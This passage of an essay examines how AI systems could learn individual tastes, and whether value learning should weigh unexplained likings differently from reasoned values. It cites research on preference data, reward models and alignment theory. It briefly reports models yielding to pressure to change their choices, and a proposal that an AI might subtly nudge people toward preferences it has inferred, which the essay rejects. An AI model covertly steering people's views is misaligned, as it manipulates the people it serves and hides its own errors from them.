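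Shenfeld and colleagues found a larger difference with chatbot answers. Answers that followed a participant's own written instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. Answers based on five of the participant's choices won 76.7% of the time, and those based on ten won 80.2%. But language models playing the participants made most of those choices and judged the results. A model acting out a written profile may be more consistent than a person, which would make its taste easier to learn.

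The study closest to literary taste is Chen and colleagues' LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers stated their reading preferences and then each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. Their stated preferences were of limited use in modelling their choices. In PRISM, however, people who wrote that they wanted shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. Their general priorities, such as how much they cared about creativity compared with accuracy, didn't predict this. People can also misjudge what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency didn't predict when they wanted it.

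Developers sometimes collect choices without reasons and add the reasons later. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs of stories and gave only their verdicts. The researchers then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to analyse each pair and pick a winner. They kept its analysis only if it agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first. About 1,400 pairs passed this test. In the other two thirds, the screenwriter may have responded to something that Gemini missed. The researchers trained a reward model to imitate the analyses they had kept, then used the remaining verdicts to correct its judgments. The reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of new pairs. Its reasons sound like a screenwriter's, but it learned them from Gemini's analyses.

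### Learning from an author's works

A person can also convey a taste by giving examples. Someone who can't say what she loves about Marilynne Robinson's prose might give a friend three of the novels and ask for more like those.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well AI models could imitate 50 well-known authors, including Robinson. Writers from leading American graduate programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was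 which. The readers were 28 experts from the same graduate programmes, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

The table shows the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage.

| Readers | What they judged | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
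| Experts | Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts | Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Quality of the writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. Judging quality, they chose the prompted models' passages only about 27% of the time, but the fine-tuned models' passages 58% of the time. Judging style, they chose the fine-tuned models' passages 74% of the time. This was partly because fine-tuning removed habits that put experts off, such as clichés. A program for detecting AI writing caught 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

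This suggests that an author's complete works can teach a model things about style that a written description and 20 excerpts don't. The prompted models had examples too, though far fewer, so the result doesn't cleanly compare descriptions with examples. The models also date from 2024, and a current one might do much better from a prompt.

The models learned how 30 authors write. Readers liked the results, but the models did not learn any reader's taste. The general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled individual readers' judgments of stories and found that the readers fell into two groups, one largely of general readers and the other largely of experts, even though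 the models had no information about anyone's background. A single system trained on everybody's votes would mostly reflect the taste of the larger group.

### Swapped answers

All these methods rely on the assumption that a person's choices are evidence of what they like. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, challenges that assumption by adapting the face-swapping experiment to people who compare chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better.

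People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people didn't object to any. One person had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

However, only 21% of the explanations drew on the answer on the screen, while 35% fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. About as many were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it". So in at least a third of the swaps, people seem to have remembered something of what they had preferred. Across the experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though several mentioned them only in a questionnaire at the end.

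In a separate experiment that used no data from the 50 participants, Wu tested whether wrong labels damage reward models. Wu took 160,800 existing comparisons, reversed some of them at random, and trained two small reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved in one model when 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the other when 33% were wrong. Accuracy hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem.

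Random errors weaken a clear preference long before they overturn it, as the ice-cream counter example shows. If a careless clerk reverses 10% of the 100 customers' choices at random, seven votes for coffee become votes for vanilla and three go the other way. That leaves 66 for coffee, and its lead falls from 0.85 to 0.66. With 30% reversed, the lead is 0.32, and it disappears only when the clerk reverses half of the votes.

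Errors did much more harm in close comparisons than in clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers had the closest scores, the gap between preferred and rejected answers almost vanished, whereas reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This matters because people are probably most likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference. Wu also used the reward models trained on reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. But labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so no method could have learned from them.

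The swaps don't show how many labels are wrong in practice, because Wu's participants chose an answer before the swap, and an ordinary system would have recorded that choice correctly. The experiment was also small, with 50 people, one website and one set of answers. Language models classified the explanations, although Wu reports checking the results by hand. People who compare answers for a living often see both on the screen throughout, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

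Replacing people with language models wouldn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false report between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead pressed models to reconsider a choice, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### Unstable or only weak?

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so how we ask affects what we record. That may well be true of these answers, which the participants had never seen before, had no use for and would never see again. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that people wanted different things from an answer. If someone barely prefers one paragraph about Lucifer to another, they have little reason to remember which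 one they preferred.

The stranger's taste for coffee may be less fragile. Private tastes can be stable, as Hönekopp found with faces, even if a single choice between two similar things is due to chance. A system therefore needs more than a few comparisons to learn a taste.

Wu could have tested stability more directly by showing people the same pair twice. If people had picked differently the second time, a developer would know to give those comparisons less weight. Developers could also let people say they have no preference. That might be the stranger's only accurate answer when comparing two brands of coffee ice cream that taste almost the same.

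## Should value learning treat likings differently from reasoned values?

A system that has learned someone's taste still needs a way to decide how much that taste should count, especially when other people want something else. Suppose a council plans to build flats on an old car park and uses an AI system to help weigh residents' views of the design. Ruth lives opposite and hates the planned building. When the council asks her why, she says, "I don't know, I just hate it." Her neighbour Tom hates it just as much because he thinks it will shade his greenhouse. Ruth's answer gives the council nothing to check, whereas a surveyor can find out whether Tom is right about the shade.

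### Adding up preferences

One approach gives Ruth's dislike the same weight as Tom's. The system learns how strongly each person favours or opposes each outcome, represents this as a utility function, and satisfies everyone's preferences as far as it can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and think it dominates work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 alignment papers and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

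The approach suits brute likings well, since nobody has to defend a taste for coffee ice cream before it counts. A rule that gave extra weight to preferences with reasons would favour people who are good at giving reasons. Tom can describe the shadow moving across his tomatoes, but this doesn't mean the building matters more to him than to Ruth.

The economist John Harsanyi also gave a mathematical argument for adding preferences up. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent as a utility function, that the group's preferences are too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever everybody in it does. Then the group's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

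U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which of these people they will be. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for their preferences. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, the theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, and Tom and the surveyor may disagree about the shadow.

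Suppose Ruth and Tom both rate the building −6 on a scale from −10 to 10. The surveyor then shows that the shadow will miss the greenhouse by several metres, and Tom's rating rises to 0. Ruth's stays at −6. A system that stored only the two ratings couldn't have predicted this, but anyone who had talked to Tom could have.

A defender of the approach can answer that the system should follow the preferences people would have if they were better informed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) includes this among six possible targets. A system could do what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, what is objectively good for them, or what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

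Using informed preferences corrects Tom's mistake, but Gabriel points out that a rational, informed person can still want to hurt people. People also have preferences about how others behave in private, and counting these automatically could restrict other people's freedom. An objective account of what is good for a person avoids some of these problems, but the usual lists include health, shelter, education and friendship, and hating a façade is hard to fit into them.

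Gabriel favours moral principles as the target, partly because they can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's principle, for instance, lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so instructions and preferences still count within that limit. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality. Such principles could protect Ruth's taste without anyone having to explain it, but they would also have to cover cases where her taste conflicts with forty households' need for a home.

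### Starting with reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong place to start. If Tom prefers the car park to the flats, we know only that he ranks it higher. That could mean that he would choose it, that he likes it more, or that he judges it better all things considered. They want systems to learn the concepts behind these rankings, such as beauty, humour and health. They propose that a person decides by first evaluating the options in several separate ways, then weighing these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acting. Tom might compare the plans by how much light they leave him and how many homes they provide, and find that he can't say how many homes are worth an hour of sun.

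A system that understood Tom in this way could predict his view of a design he had never seen. For example, it could infer that Tom would probably stop objecting if the architect moved the block ten metres back.

It could do much less with Ruth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't exclude her, because they count desires among people's reasons and give the desire to avoid pain as an example. So "I hate looking at it" could enter the model as one of her evaluations, but it would give the system no information about other designs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that language models can supply much of the meaning of evaluative words, because the models are trained on so many of them, but the only one Ruth has used is "hate".

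They do describe how a good assistant would treat someone like Ruth. It wouldn't claim to be certain about what she wants, and if she couldn't compare two options, it would help her choose without pretending to know which was better. It could show her other designs and let her react. It would also recognize that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, which is sensible when a man trying to stop smoking asks for a cigarette. But if Ruth has often said the town needs more housing, an assistant might treat her hatred of the building as a lapse from her real values, when she may care about both the housing and the design.

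### An interview with Ruth

Perhaps Ruth would have more to say if someone asked better questions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way of asking such questions with 500 Americans. They define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but that criterion is not a value in this sense. Being quiet enough for the two of them to talk intimately might be one.

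Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. The messages were from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wanted a 10-year-old to do his homework, and someone asking for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol. Participants discussed with GPT-4 what a chatbot should consider when replying. If they offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If they were stuck, it could ask about a time when they had lived by the value. If they couldn't think of one, it could ask about somebody they admired and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 then wrote a short "values card", which participants could edit.

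Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who began with a statement such as "Abortion is murder". Participants whose opening messages were more ideological were just as likely to feel later that their values expressed what they cared about.

An interview like this might well help Ruth. The chatbot could ask about a building she loves, and she might remember the old library, where people stood talking under the deep porch when it rained. The new block has a flat wall and a keypad. She might realize that she wants a place where neighbours can bump into each other, and the architect could design one.

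But she might also accept an explanation that isn't hers. Participants in the face-swapping experiments gave confident reasons for choices they hadn't made, and Wilson's students talked themselves into liking posters they later regretted taking home. If a patient interviewer keeps asking Ruth for a value, she will probably produce one. The 97% figure shows that the interview nearly always ends with a card, but it doesn't measure how often the card describes what moved the person before the interview. The council could test Ruth's card by having a second system read it and predict which of ten new designs she would hate. If the predictions were no better than chance, her memory of the porch probably wasn't what drove her reaction.

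If Ruth's dislike of grey brick is brute, the interview shouldn't produce a card. Klingefjord and colleagues reserve the word "value" for things that people want to uphold, honour or cherish, and Ruth may just find grey brick horrible. The next stage of their method suits tastes even less, because participants read GPT-4's stories about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. That question makes sense for someone who learns to balance honesty with tact, but not for someone who starts to prefer coffee ice cream to vanilla. Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed the method for moral questions, and that a system could learn about ice cream in some other way. Their study didn't ask about tastes, so it gives no evidence that the interview would work for tastes.

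### Is language necessary?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. LaCroix compares an AI system to someone who acts on another person's behalf, such as an employee. In a standard economic model, an employer who knew everything the employee knew could write a contract that made even a selfish employee do exactly what the employer wanted. An employee who shares the employer's goals can still fail for lack of information. Suppose one player thinks of a number and both players win a prize if the other guesses it. They want the same thing, but they will usually lose if they can't talk. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of missing information, and that complex cooperation requires language because only language can convey goals in as much detail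 as anyone needs.

Behaviour is a poor substitute for asking, because many different goals could explain the same actions. Asking is also faster. A system that relied on Ruth's behaviour to learn her opinion of the building might have to wait until it was finished and then watch where she walked.

However, Ruth can't put the missing information into words. Suppose the players in the guessing game have to match a colour instead of a number, and Ruth is thinking of a particular reddish brown. She could name it if she happened to know what the paint is called, but otherwise she will do much better by pointing to a chart. Similarly, parents learn which foods a baby likes long before the baby can talk.

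LaCroix can accept all this, because the claim is that language is necessary for robust alignment, not that it is enough. LaCroix allows that simple signals are enough for simple values, and notes that neural networks can capture knowledge that people find hard to express as rules. So Ruth is a counterexample only to the stronger view that a system can learn everything it needs by asking. Even the colour chart works better with some language, because somebody has to tell Ruth that she is choosing a brick and not a front door.

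### Feelings as evidence

A different view starts from Ruth's feeling and doesn't require her to say anything. People often talk as though they can be wrong about their own values. A woman may decide after a year as a lawyer that she never really wanted the job and was only doing what her family expected. Some alignment researchers take this talk literally. They suggest that people have beliefs about what they value, and that feelings such as pleasure and disgust are the evidence for these beliefs.

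One of their examples is escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. A man tries it and loves the taste, then finds out what he has eaten and feels sick. On reflection, he knows that he recoils from the idea of any insect in his mouth. Since this reflex explains his disgust, the disgust is little evidence of whether escamoles are worth eating by his own standards, and he may decide to order them again.

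The same reasoning can be applied to Ruth with some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she would dislike the building permanently, and an independent 50% chance that she dislikes any change to the view from her window. Either is enough to make her hate the drawings. The chance that at least one is true is

1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7.

Since she does hate the drawings, the chance that her dislike would be permanent rises from 40% to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. Then she remembers that she also hated the health centre when it was new and now thinks it's the nicest building in the street. If this convinces her that she dislikes any change, the change alone explains her feeling, and the chance of a permanent dislike falls back to 40%. The council shouldn't ignore a 40% chance, but it now has a good reason to find out more, perhaps by letting her walk around a similar building that has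 stood for ten years.

A critic of this view objects that trying a new food teaches us about the food and not about our values. The man learned what escamoles taste like when he first ate them, and he likes them. Saying that he had valued them all along without knowing it seems to add nothing. And if he stops liking them in five years, we would naturally say that his taste has changed.

Defenders reply that they don't have to believe in hidden values, because they claim only that people reason as if there were some. Someone watching a computer-generated apple on television can learn that it has a brown spot on the left, even though no apple exists. If half of the screen suddenly turns blue, she will blame the television and not the apple. Similarly, a singer who finds music dull while she has flu will blame the flu and not conclude that she has stopped loving music.

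This reply is good but incomplete, because it gives no way to decide which feelings are faults. Someone else could say that the singer loves music only when she is well, and that would fit her feelings equally. Ruth's dislike of change raises the same problem. The calculation treated it as interference, like the blue screen, but she might care about having a familiar view, as many people do. A system that dismissed this as interference would be making a choice for her.

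The critic seems to have the stronger argument about brute likings. Joan knows what rain smells like, and calling her pleasure evidence of some further value adds nothing. Treating feelings as evidence is more useful when people react to something they haven't yet experienced, as Ruth is doing. Her feeling about a drawing is evidence of how she will feel about the building, whichever side is right about values.

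### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has tried to work out how a system could combine a person's conflicting attitudes. He starts with partial preferences, his term for comparisons that people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong lets these change how much the others count. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, to produce a single utility function.

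Suppose Ruth's hatred of the façade is worth −6, and she would also enjoy the bakery the council plans for the ground floor, which is worth 4. The total is −2, so she is against the building. But she is embarrassed by her hostility to new buildings and wishes it influenced her less. If the system halves the −6 in response, her total becomes −3 + 4 = 1, and she is in favour.

This method accounts for the fact that people don't stand behind all their feelings equally, which the other methods can fail to do. It also leaves room for untidy likings. Armstrong thinks a very elegant account of someone's preferences could be dangerous, because the elegance might come from leaving out things the person cares about.

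But Ruth's verdict now depends on the decision to halve the −6. If the system had reduced it by only a fifth, to −4.8, she would still have been against the building. Her embarrassment has no numerical value, so somebody has to decide how much effect it should have. The embarrassment may also deserve less respect than the dislike, like the shame of the man who enjoys sentimental songs.

Ruth's silence is less of a problem in theory, because a comparison in her head doesn't have to be in words. In practice, nobody knows how to find such comparisons reliably, so the system would probably have to show her pairs of designs, as it would under any other approach.

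Ruth may also reject the result. If the system told her she was really in favour of the building, she would probably reply that no machine knows her mind better than she does. Armstrong anticipated this reaction, and suggested that if the combined preferences seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to nudge people towards them subtly. That would be a mistake in Ruth's case, because her protest is some of the best evidence that the system has got her wrong, and the error would go undetected if the system quietly talked her out of it.

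### Prejudice and disgust

Each of these approaches can give Ruth's dislike some weight, but doing so as a general policy faces a serious objection. A man down the road doesn't want immigrants living near him, and he can't say why either. If the system counts Ruth's unexplained aversion, it seems it must also count his.

People often hold moral views that they can't defend. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this "moral dumbfounding" in an unpublished 2000 paper, for which they interviewed about thirty students. In one of their stories, the siblings Julie and Mark have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong, citing the risk of a disabled baby or of emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many gave up their reasons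 but still said they knew it was wrong, even though they couldn't explain why.

The researchers also asked the students to drink juice after dipping a sterilized cockroach in it, and some refused although they accepted that the juice was safe. That refusal is a brute disliking and needs no defence, since nobody is obliged to drink the juice. The verdict on Julie and Mark is different because it condemns other people. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually begin as quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards.

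In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that most of these people weren't dumbfounded. When asked, many participants said they didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking such an important rule was wrong in itself. Once the researchers set aside everyone with either kind of reason, hardly anyone was left who condemned the siblings without a reason.

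Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. When they excluded only people who had both mentioned a reason and later agreed with it, they found dumbfounding again. So dumbfounding is probably real, but less common than the original interviews suggest.

Royzman's criticism also applies to Ruth. The council's drawings show the block on a sunny day, with mature trees and a child holding a balloon. She may doubt that it will look anything like that, even if she can't quite say so. An interviewer who tells her to "assume that it will look like this" doesn't remove her reason for worrying.

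### Leaving some preferences out

Several philosophers and economists have proposed counting all of people's preferences except the objectionable ones. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*), Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, we care about satisfying other people's preferences because we wish them well, and wishing one person well can't oblige us to help him hurt another. If a man enjoys humiliating waiters, his enjoyment would not count, whether or not he could give reasons for it.

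This rule may not cover the man who objects to immigrants, because he might want them to be happy, but somewhere else. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, which are for things a person would enjoy or use, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, and others want it because they think theatres are immoral. If the town counts these preferences, swimmers get extra weight because others admire them, and theatregoers lose out because their neighbours disapprove of them. Dworkin thought both were unfair, so his objection applies to kind external preferences as well as hostile ones.

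Ng, an economist who discusses Harsanyi's argument, also wants social decisions to ignore altruism and malice, but only when they don't affect the welfare of the person who feels them. This seems too lenient in one respect, because if the man down the road is miserable whenever he sees his new neighbours, his welfare suffers, and that would still count against letting them live there.

*Combining individual preference utility functions*, a short note from Armstrong's project, considers two rules for a machine. The first is to drop all preferences about other people, but this would also remove most people's wish for others to have basic rights and most of their views about how society should work. The second is to drop only the wish for others to suffer. This would still allow punishment that deters crime, but it would be hard to apply, since wanting a higher status than your neighbour is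 much the same as wanting your neighbour to have a lower one.

Robert Goodin defended this kind of filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He thought a society should sometimes filter preferences before counting them, rather than rely only on rights to block bad results afterwards. Part of his case is that this can respect people's own wishes, since many people have desires they would rather not act on. He also thought people filter their own preferences when they have to argue for them in public, because they drop the ones they would be ashamed to defend.

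A filter that removes whatever people can't defend in public will remove harmless likings along with prejudices. Public argument would probably silence some bigots, but it might also silence Ruth. A woman who can say only "I just hate it" at a council meeting is likely to keep quiet or complain about something else, such as parking. Joan left the smell of rain out of her paragraph about the yard, though she had no reason to be ashamed of liking it.

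### Looking at a building and living in it

A better filter might depend on what the attitude is about. It would require people to justify verdicts on how others may live, but not likings about their own experience, such as how a building looks from their window.

The council could apply this by asking Ruth both whether she would like looking at the building every day and whether the council should build it. "No, I'd hate it" is a complete answer to the first question. The second also involves the people who need flats, so her feelings are only one consideration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment well, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should offer such a model, because the users weren't asked about the copyright holders.

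But Ruth may not know what her dislike is about. Nisbett and Wilson's students thought they disliked a teacher's accent when they really disliked his coldness. Ruth might likewise believe she hates the brick when she hates the idea of who will live behind it. To test this, the council could show her the same façade several times over a few weeks, sometimes describing the future residents as retired teachers and sometimes as refugees, and then vary the façade while keeping the residents the same. If her ratings changed with the façade, she would have a brute dislike of the kind that needs no defence. If they changed with the residents, the council would know that something else was involved, even if she sincerely denied it.

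Some attitudes are about both a person's own experience and other people. Dworkin's example is a white law student who prefers white classmates. The student may honestly say that he enjoys their company more, but his enjoyment depends on a view about who belongs in the class. If personal enjoyment were enough to exempt a liking from criticism, he could justify excluding people by calling his prejudice a taste.

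It therefore matters how a decision affects other people, as well as what the liking is about. Nobody can demand that the man who falls for certain faces go out with someone he doesn't find attractive, even if all the faces he likes belong to people of one race. But if he lets the same liking decide whom he hires, he takes something from the other applicants, who have a claim to be treated fairly and are entitled to a reason.

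Requiring reasons for verdicts about other people can also be a mistake. Suppose a woman visits her uncle's care home and comes away certain that something is badly wrong, although she can't say what. She may have unconsciously noticed that the residents stop talking when a certain nurse walks in. She would then have good grounds that she can't state, like the student who has seen how good Shakespeare is. Somebody should investigate, rather than ignore her or sack the nurse on her word.

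The man who objects to immigrants could ask for the same treatment, and up to a point he should get it. If he feels that something is wrong, the council can find out whether there has been any trouble. If there hasn't, he has no further claim, because he wants other people to live somewhere else, and his feeling doesn't give them a reason to accept that. Ruth is reporting how the building will make her life worse, much as she might report that a new road would keep her awake, and she isn't asking anyone to accept a verdict.

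Ruth's dislike of the façade matters, but it shouldn't stop the council from housing forty households that need somewhere to live. Changing the colour of the brick, however, might add very little to the price. The council could show her a dozen façades in pairs, repeat the comparisons a week later, and ask the other people who will see the building to do the same. If Ruth picks the reddish brown both times and nobody else has a strong preference, the architect might as well use it. If she objects to the tenants, changing the brick won't satisfy her, and the council should build the flats anyway.
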